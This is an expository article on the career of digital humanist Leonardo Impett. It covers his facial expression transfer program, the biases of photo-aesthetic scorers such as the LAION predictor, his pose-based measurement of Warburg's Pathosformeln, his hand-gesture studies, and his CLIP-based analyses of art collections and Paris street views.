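# Leonardo Impett's career and work, from computational art history to the critical study of AI

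## Engineering at Cambridge and the move to Lausanne, up to 2015

Leonardo Impett works in the digital humanities, which applies computational methods to the humanities and uses the humanities' methods to study computing. He is Associate Professor in Digital Humanities at the University of Cambridge, on leave until 2030 to lead Machine Visual Culture, a research group at the Bibliotheca Hertziana, the Max Planck Institute for Art History in Rome. His current Cambridge staff page, *Dr. Leonardo Impett*, gives this title, but an older Cambridge page and the Bibliotheca Hertziana's *Leonardo Impett, Ph.D* still list him as Assistant Professor.

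Impett came to art history and artificial intelligence as an engineer. He has used computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images, to study large numbers of paintings, and he now studies the vision systems themselves as part of the history of images.

### Engineering and the Rainbow Group

Impett grew up in Cambridge and studied engineering there, at St John's College. According to the Fitzwilliam Museum's *Dr Leo Impett*, a short biography from his time as a doctoral student, his master's thesis applied machine learning to experimental violin acoustics. A machine-learning program adjusts itself until its answers fit the examples it is given, so the programmer does not have to write out the rules for the task. The University of Cambridge's *Virtual violins* describes an earlier project by other Cambridge researchers, including the engineer Jim Woodhouse, to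 match the violin's measurable acoustics to what listeners hear and judge. It does not mention Impett, but he met the same difficulty of fitting measurements to people's judgements when he turned to photographs.

He also worked in the Rainbow Group of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, under Alan Blackwell. Two publications from 2014 both give his affiliation as the Department of Engineering. In the first, *A Facial Affect Mapping Engine*, Impett, Baltrušaitis and Robinson (2014) present FAME, a computer vision program that transfers the expression from one face in a video to another in real time. They had in mind games that teach people, including children with autism, to express and recognise emotions.

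FAME first finds landmark points on both faces in each frame and estimates how each head is turned. It joins the points into a mesh of triangles and warps each face to a neutral shape. This separates the face's shape, which is the mesh, from its texture, which is the image stretched over the mesh. The program can exaggerate or dampen an expression by changing the shape, then fit the second person's texture to the result. It also carries over the wrinkles and shadows that come with an expression. Finally, it treats the red, green and blue values of a face as roughly bell-shaped distributions and gives the new face the average and spread of the old one. A colour value *x* from a face with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* becomes *M* + (*S*/*s*)(*x* − *m*), where *M* and *S* are the target's mean and standard deviation. FAME ran at 15 to 30 frames a second on an ordinary PC.

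The other publication, *Mephistophone* (Wollner, Herman and colleagues, 2014, with Impett and Blackwell as co-authors), describes a musical instrument with a flexible sheet of about 100 by 70 centimetres stretched over a grid of 32 motors, of a type made for radio-controlled sailing boats. Each motor has a position sensor beside it. A performer can press a gesture into the sheet for the sensors to record, or the motors can move the sheet to play a gesture back, but the prototype could not do both at once.

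The instrument appeared on stage in *The Crackle*, Matthew Herbert's chamber opera on the Faust legend for the Royal Opera House's youth company. According to the Crucible Network's *The Mephistophone*, a Cambridge project page, it played a "Remembering Table", one part of the bargain by which a school music teacher accepts technology to pay for and transform his classroom. The page also describes the device as artificially intelligent, changing shape in response to the sounds around it. The technical report is more cautious and puts the machinery for matching sounds to gestures in a diagram of future work. Patrick Wollner led the team, according to the Crucible Network's *The Crackle*, so Impett was one of several builders. The opera opened on 5 April 2014, according to the BBC's *A guide to playing a new instrument*, not in May as the Crucible Network states.

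### The "prettiest" photographs

According to the Fitzwilliam biography, Impett briefly studied nanotechnology at the University of Tokyo and then worked on image aesthetics for Microsoft Research in Cairo. In Selwyn College's 2026 interview, *Dr Leo Impett*, he described the Cairo job as a summer internship spent on an algorithm for finding the "prettiest" photos. He did not explain how it worked, but the general method is well documented in other programs of this kind.

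A program that scores photographs learns from examples, called training data. The standard collection is AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), which computer vision researchers took from an online photography competition in 2012. According to *NIMA* (2017), AVA holds about 255,000 pictures from nearly 900 themed contests. Amateur photographers scored each picture from 1 to 10, with some 200 votes per picture on average. The program has to predict the average vote a new photograph would have received.

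A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour. The simplest way for a program to analyse it is to use those numbers to measure how bright, varied or red the picture is. This can identify an underexposed shot but can't distinguish a face from a wall. In *There Is a Digital Art History* (2023), Impett and the Californian scholar Fabian Offert explain the difficulty by comparing images with text. Text is already divided into words and sentences, with full stops to show where sentences end, but nothing in a grid of pixels marks where one object stops and the next begins. They recall that in 2012 the art historian Horst Bredekamp cited specialists who thought that even in a thousand years no computer would recognise van Gogh's painted chair as a chair. A commercial vision program now does so easily.

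The change came from neural networks, which pass an image's pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result. During training, the program compares the network's output for each example with the correct answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Many vision networks learned in this way to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of some 14 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. The network treats the names as arbitrary labels, but to produce them it has to condense each picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, which is also useful for other purposes. Similar pictures have similar embeddings, although the similarity can be shallow. One such network often confused birds with aeroplanes, both of which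 photographers tend to capture against the sky.

With an embedding in hand, scoring is not difficult. Write the embedding as *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ. The simplest scorer computes

*score* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

and training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the squared differences between the scores and the voters' averages, summed over all the examples, are as small as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to beauty. A weight is large and positive because pictures with that feature did well with the people who voted.

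So it matters who voted. The scorer whose origins are best known is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor of 2022, which Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher and founder of the non-profit LAION, made on his own. Its scores determined which pictures were used to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It takes its embeddings from CLIP, a model released by OpenAI in 2021 that places images and texts in one shared space, and turns them into a score with linear layers, which together amount to the weighted sum above. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used the code, the documentation and an unlisted video to trace the predictor's training images. About 60% of the 428,632 images were AVA's contest photographs. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures that AI enthusiasts had made and rated, with the 50 most active volunteers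 supplying 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen people rated the rest. Schuhmann chose the design by looking at the results, and balanced the three collections according to what he called his "subjective taste".

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on art. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum in New York, only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian work. On WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western painting, 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, passed the threshold, compared with one of Picasso's 762.

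Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, but the museum figures only partly support them. European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly as Islamic art, with one image in 37,709 above the threshold, and Greek and Roman art had none in 30,011. Apparently, photographs of objects score poorly wherever the objects come from, a possibility Taylor and colleagues also raise. The WikiArt result is harder to explain this way, since Cortès and Picasso both painted pictures. There the predictor gives higher scores to realism, roughly as one would expect when most of its training set is competition photographs.

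Averaging the votes also causes problems. Voters on the competition site were judging how well a picture met a theme, and pictures for themes such as fear received lower marks, so the same average means different things in different contests. Voters also disagreed with one another. For roughly half of AVA's photographs, the standard deviation of the votes is above 1.4, and both *NIMA* and the researchers who collected AVA associate a wide spread with unconventional pictures. A photograph that gets a 5 or a 6 from everybody and one that gets 2s from half the voters and 9s from the rest can both average 5.5, and a program that learns only from averages cannot learn that half the voters rated the second one highly.

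Other researchers interpret these scorers differently. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on a newer image generator, finds that the LAION predictor overrates anime and casual snapshots, and attributes this to the AI-art communities that supplied its examples. Those communities supplied only about a third of the training images, so they can hardly be the full explanation, and the report illustrates each scorer's bias with a handful of pictures chosen to show it. The disagreement over people is sharper. Taylor and colleagues found that images with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to pass the 6.5 threshold, and those mentioning men less likely. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) argues that earlier audits never separated the effect of such an attribute from the rest of the composition. It tests attributes within single images on four scorers,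 including the LAION predictor, and concludes that they favour image fidelity, not demographic groups. If that is right, the finding about women needs another explanation, but the finding about Picasso is unaffected because it did not concern the people in the picture.

Impett's view of the Cairo work is close to the account by Taylor and colleagues. He told his interviewer that filtering out blurred and accidental photos is unproblematic, but that as the algorithms improve "it starts to get dodgy", because the tastes of tech workers and amateur photographers come to determine what counts as pretty. He called it one of the first moments when he really started thinking about the cultural politics of AI and images. He was looking back about a decade or more later, after making the subject his profession, and the two publications of 2014 don't mention such concerns. FAME, for instance, mentions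 skin colour once, to report that its colour matching works well despite large differences in skin colour. His memory may still be accurate. He is right on the substance in any case, since amateur photographers scored AVA and AI enthusiasts scored most of what Schuhmann added to it.

### Arrival at EPFL

In 2015 Impett moved to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and joined its Image and Visual Representation Lab. Sabine Süsstrunk has led the lab since 1999, and EPFL's *Sabine Süsstrunk* profile lists computational image quality and aesthetics among her main research areas. The lab was an obvious choice for Impett, who had been ranking photographs. But his degree came from EPFL's doctoral programme in digital humanities, which was so new that he was only its second graduate, as EPFL reported when he defended his thesis in 2020. Süsstrunk was also the first director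 of the university's Digital Humanities Institute, from 2015 to 2020. She supervised the thesis with Franco Moretti, a literary historian from Stanford who lectured regularly at EPFL.

Moretti brought two ideas that Impett would carry over from books to pictures, the first of which was distant reading. In *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000), Moretti argued that close reading depends on a very small canon, because people give a single text that much attention only if they believe that few texts matter. To learn about all the others, he argued, scholars have to stop reading them one by one and study literature from a distance, which he called "a condition of knowledge". In practice this came to mean using computers to analyse large bodies of text.

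The other idea is operationalisation, turning a concept into steps that measure something. In his 2013 essay *Operationalizing*, Moretti took it from the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who held in 1927 that the concept of length is nothing more than the set of operations by which we determine length. Moretti's literary example is "character-space", the critic Alex Woloch's term for the amount of a narrative given to a character. Graham Sack had estimated it in nineteenth-century novels by counting how often each character's name occurs, a proxy that rises and falls with character-space. Moretti thought one could measure character-space directly, since texts consist of words and words can be counted.

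Scoring photos for prettiness is also operationalisation, and a rather careless case of it. Woloch's concept already concerns an amount, so a word count stays close to it. The average vote on a competition website is a proxy for prettiness, which is not an amount and which nobody has first defined. Bridgman's strict view makes this odder still, because "pretty" would then simply mean whatever those voters liked.

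Impett set out what he hoped to do with these ideas in *Early Modern Computer Vision*, a research statement written before he had his doctorate. He proposed to do for visual art what the Stanford Literary Lab, Moretti's research group, had done for fiction. He granted that images are harder to compute with than words, but argued that computer vision now offered the means to close the gap. His main example was gesture, which a program can study by recognising the poses of bodies. He turned to the art historian Aby Warburg for a concept of gesture to operationalise.

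## Measuring gesture in Warburg's atlas: the doctorate, 2015 to 2020

Aby Warburg was still rearranging the Mnemosyne Atlas when he died in October 1929, leaving it unfinished. He had conceived it in 1926 as a series of black panels, each about 170 by 140 centimetres, to which he attached black-and-white photographs of paintings, sculptures, coins, stamps, tarot cards and newspaper clippings. The last of the three main versions has 63 panels and 971 images, and he had about 200 panels in mind. He wrote very little to accompany the pictures, and it is not obvious in what order to look at those on a panel. His general aim was to show, by putting pictures from different centuries side by side, that certain forms return.

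The forms that mattered most to Warburg were the Pathosformeln (singular Pathosformel), repeatable bodily formulas that express extreme emotion. He introduced the word in a 1905 essay on Dürer, using pictures of frenzied women killing Orpheus. In a Venetian woodcut of 1497, the women raise their swords over Orpheus, who lifts his left arm to protect himself. Much the same figure appears on a Greek vase of about 470 BC and in Dürer's version of 1494. Warburg thought that Renaissance artists took such formulas from antiquity when they needed to show a body overcome by passion.

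The likeness between these figures is easy to see and hard to measure. Impett and Moretti (2017), in *Totentanz. Operationalizing Aby Warburg's Pathosformeln*, tried to measure it, and as far as they knew nobody had done so before. The Stanford Literary Lab issued the essay as a pamphlet, and *New Left Review* published it in the same year. The title means "dance of death", after the rows of skeletons that the method produces. Most of the technical work came from an earlier paper that Impett wrote with his supervisor, Impett and Süsstrunk (2016), *Pose and Pathosformel in Aby Warburg's Bilderatlas*. (Bilderatlas, "atlas of images", is another name for the same work.)

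### Why they measured only the body

Impett and Moretti began by breaking the concept into parts. They wanted one that was both measurable and essential, and they warned against picking a marginal feature because it was easy to count. They chose the movement of the whole body, which in practice meant the arms and legs.

Leaving out the face needed some defence. Warburg had read Darwin's *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* and wrote in his journal that he had at last found a book that helped him. Darwin concentrates on the face for 32 of the book's 34 images of human emotion. Yet Warburg, who could write very well about faces in portraits, did not connect them with pathos. Impett and Moretti think he was right, because pathos in the old sense overpowers a person, whereas someone who expresses a feeling with a slight movement of the eyebrows already has some control over it.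 They left out hands and fingers for the same reason, as too subtle.

Leaving out hair and clothing is harder to justify, because Warburg himself described flowing hair and drapery in Botticelli as an outward sign of inner emotion. Impett and Moretti defend the omission on the grounds that their program could pick out one of Warburg's most famous figures without any drapery, and they conclude that drapery is not indispensable to evoking emotion. That conclusion goes too far, because the program sorted bodies by their angles. Its success shows that drapery is unnecessary for sorting them, but is not evidence about what moves a viewer.

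In the conference abstract *From Mnemosyne to Terpsichore*, Impett and Süsstrunk (2017) found some support in psychology for reducing a body to a few points. In experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, people who saw only ten or twelve points of light on a moving body could still recognise walking or dancing, and even the person's emotion. Impett and Süsstrunk's reduction is similar, but the bodies in the Atlas are still.

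### From a painted figure to eleven angles

The photographs of Warburg's panels were too coarse to show many of the smaller figures, so the researchers looked for better reproductions. They then hired workers through CrowdFlower, an online platform that divides a large job among many people. Three workers drew boxes around the human figures in each image. The researchers combined the boxes and cropped each figure into a separate picture, on which three workers marked the main points of the body. Separating the figures ensured that all three marked the same one, so their annotations could be averaged. According to Impett and Süsstrunk's slides for the 2016 paper, this produced 1,665 bodies from 313 images, on 21 of the 63 panels.

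Joining the points gives a stick figure of twelve segments: upper and lower arms, upper and lower legs, shoulders, neck and spine. It has no hips because clothing usually hides them and the workers placed them almost at random in early trials.

Next, the program turns each figure until its spine is vertical and, if necessary, flips it so that the higher arm is on the left. Otherwise the upside-down figures on Greek pots and star maps would have dominated the data. Impett and Moretti admit that straightening the spine is questionable, since the twisted trunk is part of what makes the ancient statue of Laocoön, a priest struggling with snakes, so expressive. The program then records the angles of the eleven segments other than the spine, and this list is the skeleton vector. It doesn't record the body's size or proportions, so a giant and a child in the same pose have the same vector.

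This example compares two vectors using invented numbers. Pose A is a woman striding with one arm raised, and pose B is a man standing with his arms at his sides. The angles are in degrees, clockwise from straight up.

| Segment | Pose A | Pose B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 10 | 355 | 15 |
| Left shoulder | 280 | 265 | 15 |
| Right shoulder | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Left upper arm | 320 | 190 | 130 |
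| Left forearm | 350 | 185 | 165 |
| Right upper arm | 150 | 170 | 20 |
| Right forearm | 120 | 175 | 55 |
| Left thigh | 200 | 185 | 15 |
| Left shin | 215 | 180 | 35 |
| Right thigh | 155 | 175 | 20 |
| Right shin | 190 | 180 | 10 |

("Left" and "right" are the viewer's.) Each difference is measured the shorter way round the circle, so the necks, at 10 and 355 degrees, are only 15 degrees apart. For angles *a* and *b*, this is the smaller of |*a* − *b*| and 360 − |*a* − *b*|. The simplest way to get a single distance is to add up the column, which comes to 480, of which the raised arm accounts for 295. If the woman is swinging a sword, and a third figure waves at a friend with her limbs at exactly the same angles, the distance between the two women is zero.

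Impett and Süsstrunk note that such distances are meaningful only when they are short. It makes sense to call two striding figures close, but it is unclear whether a sitting person is closer to one who is standing or to one who is lying down. They therefore grouped the bodies first and compared them in detail only within each group.

Impett and Moretti grouped the bodies using k-means clustering, in which the researcher sets the number of groups and the program finds them. The program starts with a provisional centre for each group, assigns every body to the nearest centre, and then moves each centre to the average of the bodies assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Because the data are angles, the averages have to be calculated around a circle, so that the average of 350 and 10 degrees is 0, not 180. Impett and Moretti chose sixteen groups, a number they call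 a pragmatic compromise. Too few groups would put unlike poses together, and too many would split poses that belong together. A second program then arranged the bodies inside each group in a tree, with the most similar poses on neighbouring branches.

### The nymph

Before the large test, they tried the vectors on a single panel, Panel 46. It has 27 images and focuses on a young servant in Ghirlandaio's fresco *The Birth of John the Baptist*, who strides in with a basket on her head. Warburg called her the nymph. In 1900 his friend André Jolles wrote to him, as if in love, that he kept meeting her elsewhere, as Salome, as Judith with the severed head, and even as an angel.

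Impett and Moretti turned every fully visible body on the panel into a skeleton vector of eleven angles and computed the first principal component, a weighted sum of those angles. Weighted sums are also used to score photographs, but here nobody supplies the right answers. The program chooses the weights that make the sums vary as much as possible from one body to the next. The forearm varied most. All the nymphs fell on one side of the resulting scale and all the other figures on the other.

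The result is impressive for such a crude description of a body. Impett and Moretti emphasise that the component is a statistical property of the data, independent of anyone's agenda. That is true of the weights but less true of the data, because Warburg had assembled the panel around one often-repeated figure and the researchers had already decided to count only limbs. In such a collection, the widest variation may well lie between the repeated figure and everybody else. The test therefore shows that eleven angles can capture a likeness that Warburg saw. The larger test is more useful for judging whether they can reveal one that nobody has pointed out.

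### Sixteen clusters

When Impett and Moretti drew the average skeleton of each of the sixteen clusters, seven looked agitated. They went back to the pictures and found that the bodies in clusters 6, 11 and 16 were stable, because they were kneeling, sitting or lying down. Cutting the figures out of their surroundings had removed the chairs and floors that would have made this clear. Cluster 5 was the most contorted, but its 21 figures came mostly from vases and astrological maps, where people somersault through the sky without any particular feeling. Impett and Moretti concluded that extreme emotion requires physical turbulence, but not the most extreme turbulence.

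They found the Pathosformeln in the remaining clusters, 1, 7 and 13. Cluster 1 had the most, among them Ghirlandaio's nymph, Judith's maid with the head of Holophernes, Botticelli's Spring, Fortuna holding her sail, Laocoön and the dying Orpheus. It included two versions of the Laocoön statue, one with the right arm stretched upwards, as in Warburg's photograph, and one with the arm bent back, as in a later restoration. Clusters 7 and 13 included Atlas under his globe and the death of Pentheus, who, like Orpheus, was killed by frenzied women.

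The printed sizes of the sixteen clusters add up to 1,655, ten fewer than the stated total. Clusters 1, 7 and 13 hold 195 bodies, about 12% of either total.

Impett and Süsstrunk reported that over 80% of the figures in cluster 1 were Pathosformeln that Warburg or later scholars had identified, and that almost every identified Pathosformel was in that cluster. They treated the few in clusters 7 and 13 as borderline cases. The pamphlet, from the same year, is more cautious about cluster 1 and gives clusters 7 and 13 a larger role. After looking at the paintings, Impett and Moretti discarded 202 of the 397 bodies in the seven agitated clusters. Their claim that the algorithm identified the Pathosformeln and separated them from other bodies leaves out this manual sorting.

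In a preliminary result, Impett and Süsstrunk also found that the nymph had almost no ancient counterpart in the Atlas, although between 20% and 50% of the figures in each cluster were ancient. This is odd because, in Warburg's theory of the survival of antiquity, the nymph was supposed to embody its return. Only a third of the panels had been annotated, and Warburg chose every picture, so the result may reflect his selection more than ancient art.

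### One formula or many

The researchers had also expected the Pathosformeln to separate from one another. Warburg usually wrote of them in the plural, and an early notebook page has a large grid for sorting them, with rows for running, dancing, pursuit and triumph. (The grid seems to be empty in the published photograph.) Instead, the program put the nymph next to Laocoön, and Fortuna next to Orpheus.

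In 2016 Impett and Süsstrunk reported that similar poses can represent "wildly different emotions". They regarded this as a weakness and suspected that it came from describing bodies as static. A year later they and Moretti treated it as a discovery that the Pathosformeln had an underlying unity art historians had missed.

Impett and Moretti explain the unity by comparison with contrapposto, the stance of Michelangelo's *David*, in which arms and legs balance each other and the whole body makes one fluid movement. They argue that in a Pathosformel the arms and legs do different things. Laocoön holds off the snakes with his arms while he tries to move his legs, and Fortuna has to manage a sail and keep her footing on the waves. A specialist in biomechanics at EPFL told them that nobody could hold such poses for long. They borrow the word "oxymoron" from the art historian Maria Luisa Catoni,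 who had used it for a mourning woman on a fifteenth-century Florentine tomb. The woman rushes forward to help while flinging her arms backwards, as if to admit that help is impossible. She isn't in the Atlas, but it includes a maenad with a similarly placed arm, which makes the maenad an extreme outlier in the plot of all the bodies.

The idea is attractive, and I think it owes more to Catoni and to looking at the pictures than to the clusters. The distance measure compares one limb at a time, so it can group bodies with similar arms and legs but cannot detect whether the arms and legs are at odds. The 2017 abstract gives a simpler common feature, a raised arm, usually with the other arm lowered and the body slightly twisted. A more ordinary explanation for the failure to separate the formulas is also that the method had discarded the face, the hands, the setting and the bend of the spine,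 and with them much of what distinguishes a dying man from a servant with a basket. Sixteen groups is also a coarse division of 1,665 bodies.

Impett and Moretti are confident about the shapes but "much more in the dark" about what the shapes mean. In a note, they doubt that Ghirlandaio's nymph, the test case for their whole method, is a proper Pathosformel, since she seems to be controlling her passion, if she has any.

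### What critics objected to

Boffi (2023), in *«Operationalizing Warburg». Some Methodological Notes and an Issue*, questions whether the pamphlet's iconographic example is coherent and argues that quantitative and qualitative analysis are essentially different and can interact only within precise limits. Impett and Moretti had anticipated this objection. They granted that Catoni's method of connecting individual images one by one could hardly be further from theirs, but held that the two "illuminate each other". The study partly supports both views. The clusters led the researchers to a resemblance between Laocoön and Fortuna that they had not been looking for, which is a real contribution, but they always judged by eye whether a body expressed pathos.

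*Assemblies of Points*, an article on finding similar postures in art, criticises the 2016 paper on more technical grounds. It calls the paper's grouping "semantically dubious", because a fixed division into clusters need not correspond to meaningful kinds of posture. Instead, it compares each figure with 110 reference postures, labelled from an established catalogue of subjects in Western art. The skeleton vector also changes with viewpoint. If a woman stretches her arm towards the viewer, her limbs form quite different angles on the picture surface than if she is seen from the side in the same pose. *Assemblies of Points* therefore trains a neural network on pairs of views to place views of the same pose close together.

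The article wrongly lists the 2016 paper among studies that rely on software trained on photographs, when people had marked every body by hand. That manual work limited Impett's study to a third of the Atlas. In 2016 he and Süsstrunk hoped to annotate the rest within about six months, but the pamphlet still used the same 21 panels, though it mentioned experiments in which computer vision estimated poses quite reliably. The program in *Assemblies of Points* kept some 2.36 million usable figures from 644,155 works. The paper used them to test the method on crucifixions and did not aim to discover anything new about art.

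### *Painting by Numbers*

The study of Warburg became one of three in Impett's thesis, *Painting by Numbers* (Impett, 2020). According to EPFL, he defended it online on 8 May 2020, during the pandemic, after two years of writing in Florence and Rome. The library record dates the public defence to 6 November. The thesis presents a method for computational art history in the tradition of distant reading. It is 328 pages long and far broader than the pamphlet. In each case study, Impett turns an idea about art into an algorithm.

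For the second case study he chose Michael Baxandall, the British art historian known for the "period eye". Baxandall argued in 1972 that people see pictures with skills they learned elsewhere in life. Merchants in fifteenth-century Italy, for example, had to judge the volume of barrels and sacks by eye, and painters could count on that skill when they painted solid forms.

The third case study is about divine light and Giovanni Paolo Lomazzo, a sixteenth-century Milanese painter and theorist. In his earlier research statement, Impett explained that this light suits computational study because treatises of the period describe it as physically distinct from sunlight or lamplight, and because it is common in the religious painting of the Counter-Reformation. He proposed to estimate the depth of each part of a painted room, reconstruct the room in three dimensions and use the shadows to locate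 the source of the light. One could then chart how the physical and divine light are related.

The same statement describes a more unusual experiment. Unlike the study of Warburg, which used the computer to measure old pictures, it would use the computer to test how an old theory works. Computer graphics programs use modern optics to calculate how light would fall on a scene. Impett wanted to write such programs with Renaissance optics instead and see what they produced. He thought some apparent errors in the Renaissance theory, such as Leonardo da Vinci's account of shadow-rays, would then make sense as practical shortcuts for drawing a convincing picture.

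The thesis ends by considering which kinds of art-historical thought can be treated this way. The pamphlet's rule that the measurable part of a concept must also be an essential part suggests how the three cases differ. Lomazzo's divine light is probably the easiest, because a theory of how light behaves is already partly a set of instructions for calculating it. A Pathosformel has a visible bodily form, but also an emotion that the angles do not capture. Baxandall's period eye looks hardest, because it is a habit of the people who looked at the paintings. A program that has only the paintings can at best measure what those people were likely to notice.

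## Florence, Rome, Durham and the return to Cambridge, 2018 to 2024

Impett held two research posts in Italy while he finished his thesis. In 2018 he was a fellow in digital humanities at Villa I Tatti, Harvard University's centre for Italian Renaissance studies in Florence. He then worked at the Bibliotheca Hertziana in Rome, which lists him as Digital Humanities Scientist from 2018 to 2020, though EPFL dates this post from 2019. An older University of Cambridge staff page, *Leonardo Impett*, gives his titles in Rome as "Scientific Assistant, then Scientist", so EPFL may have counted only from the second.

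By November 2020 he was an Assistant Professor in the computer science department at Durham University. In July 2021 Cambridge Digital Humanities advertised a post in the Faculty of English whose holder would convene a new master's course, the MPhil in Digital Humanities (*new vacancy university lectureship in digital humanities*). The advertisement does not name Impett, but he became the convenor, and Cambridge Digital Humanities' *new vacancy teaching associate in digital humanities* (2023) gives his title as Assistant Professor. The first students arrived in 2022. According to the University of Cambridge, one of the two core courses is Critical Technical Practice. The AI researcher Philip Agre used that phrase in the 1990s for building AI systems while questioning the assumptions behind them, a description that also fits Impett's own work in these years rather well.

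### Sacred scenes, hands and John Berger

Some of that work continued the study of gesture. With the art historian Peter Bell, Impett moved from Warburg's selection of pictures to whole categories of Christian art. In *Ikonographie und Interaktion*, Bell and Impett (2019) analysed 6,564 pictures of the Annunciation and 883 of the Baptism of Christ. They chose these scenes partly because each depends on an exchange between two figures, so they could use a program to study how the bodies respond to each other as well as how each one stands. Measurements also let them place pictures between the established iconographic types, whereas in a catalogue each picture has to go under one type.

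Bernasconi, Cetinić and Impett (2023) studied hands, which the Warburg study had left out as too subtle, in *A Computational Approach to Hand Pose Recognition in Early Modern Paintings*. They started from 5,234 photographs of paintings in the Hertziana's collection. This time a neural network called OpenPose, trained on photographs of real people, located the joints. Only 15,124 of the 18,641 details it picked out as hands showed hands, and the researchers kept 5,993 after removing duplicates and hands with misplaced joints. Valentine Bernasconi then sorted just under a quarter of these into nine poses, such as a fist, a pointing finger and palms joined in prayer.

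The researchers described each hand by the angles at its joints, as Impett had described bodies. Angles alone worked badly because a hand laid on the chest and a hand raised in prayer bend in much the same way and differ mainly in where they point, so the researchers added the direction of each bone. With both measurements, the program identified the right pose 60% of the time. Embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet reached 50%, and those from the same network retrained on American Sign Language reached only 37%. Guessing among nine equally common poses would be right about 11% of the time, so 60% is respectable, but a historian could not rely on it. The program often mistook a blessing for a pointing finger. Bernasconi and colleagues concluded that it needed more information about the scene, which an art historian would also use to tell the two apart.

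Meanwhile, Impett was turning to the vision systems themselves. With Mitra Azar of Aarhus University and Geoff Cox of London South Bank University, he edited "Ways of Machine Seeing", a special issue of the journal *AI & Society*. The title adapts *Ways of Seeing*, the 1972 television series and book in which the critic John Berger argued that looking at pictures is a political act. In the *Introduction*, Azar, Cox and Impett (2021) warn that "seeing" and "learning" are shorthand when applied to machines, which calculate likely outcomes. In another article in the issue, Bell and Fabian Offert argued that adding more varied pictures to the training data would not remove bias from a vision system, and that critics also had to examine how the system represents its input.

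Offert became Impett's closest collaborator. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2020 and teaches the history and theory of the digital humanities there. Before that he had been an assistant curator at ZKM, a centre for art and media in Karlsruhe. He and Impett published *There Is a Digital Art History* as a preprint in August 2023 and later published a revised version in the journal *Visual Resources*.

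### Drucker's question

Their title answers a 2013 paper in the same journal, "Is There a 'Digital' Art History?", by the American scholar Johanna Drucker. She distinguished digitized art history, which puts pictures and catalogues online, from digital art history, which uses computation to analyse them. The first was thriving, but she could find no breakthrough in the second and no convincing demonstration that digital methods "change the way we understand the objects of our inquiry". The art historian Claire Bishop was harsher in "Against Digital Art History" (2018). She wrote that the weight of data flattened theoretical problems, and objected that researchers increasingly began with a dataset and looked for a question afterwards.

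Impett and Offert concede much of this for the work done before about 2021, nearly all of which they class as object recognition. An object recogniser can only choose from categories fixed in advance. They gave Google's commercial program *Las Meninas*, the 1656 painting in which Velázquez shows himself at work on a canvas whose front the viewer cannot see. The program found the people and the dog, and labelled the easel "furniture". It could not have used a list of objects to work out that the painting is about making pictures, theiedea that has occupied its interpreters. Art historians had tried to improve such programs by training them further on art, but this took a great deal of data and computing power, the gains were often small, and by the time they had adapted one network, somebody had published a better one.

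So Impett and Offert assign object recognition to Drucker's first category, as an automated extension of the catalogue. They include Impett's own study of Warburg in that category.

### How CLIP compares a phrase with a picture

CLIP changed their minds about the second category. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts, whose embeddings have the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures from the web and their captions. At each step, the training program takes a batch of pictures and captions and adjusts the weights so that each picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other captions. CLIP therefore needs no list of categories. A user can type any short phrase and see how well each picture in a collection matches it.

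The usual measure of the match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here |*a*| is the length of the embedding *a*, the square root of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ². The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

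Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but three are enough for an invented example. Suppose the phrase "a photo of Paris" has the embedding (2, 1, 2), a picture of a boulevard (1, 2, 2) and a picture of a car park (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3. The boulevard scores (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. The car park scores (2×2 − 1×2 + 2×1) / (3×3) = 4/9, or about 0.44. Doubling all the boulevard's numbers would leave its score unchanged, because the score depends only on direction. A score on its own means little, but comparing the two shows that the boulevard fits the phrase better.

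Impett and Offert used a search engine built on this principle to explore the collection of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. A search for "rhythm" returned sheet music, loudspeakers, album covers and abstract prints with regular patterns. A search for "Las Meninas", which the museum does not own, returned Richard Hamilton's *Picasso's Meninas* of 1973 and two photographs that play on who is looking at whom. Impett and Offert say CLIP connected Hamilton's print to Velázquez through its composition, but the print has "Meninas" in its title, so CLIP may instead have learned the connection from a caption.

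The journal version adds stranger results from the Metropolitan Museum. "Rothko" brought up red Renaissance silk, in which texture affects colour much as it does in Rothko's paintings. "Mondrian" brought up unrelated objects photographed next to a colour calibration card.

### Paris, naked and nude

Impett and Offert then ran two experiments, which they present as suggestions for further work. For the first, they collected 10,000 pictures of Paris from Google Street View, taken at regular intervals of latitude and longitude, and scored how well each matched "A photo of Paris". The high scores were mostly within about four kilometres of the Île de la Cité, and scores fell towards the edge of the city. The Arc de Triomphe scored especially high. One of the lowest-scoring pictures showed the car park of a modern nine-storey housing development. The places that best matched "A photo of Los Angeles"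 were scattered, with a few concentrations on the outskirts, and the best match for New York showed a bus in front of a brutalist office block.

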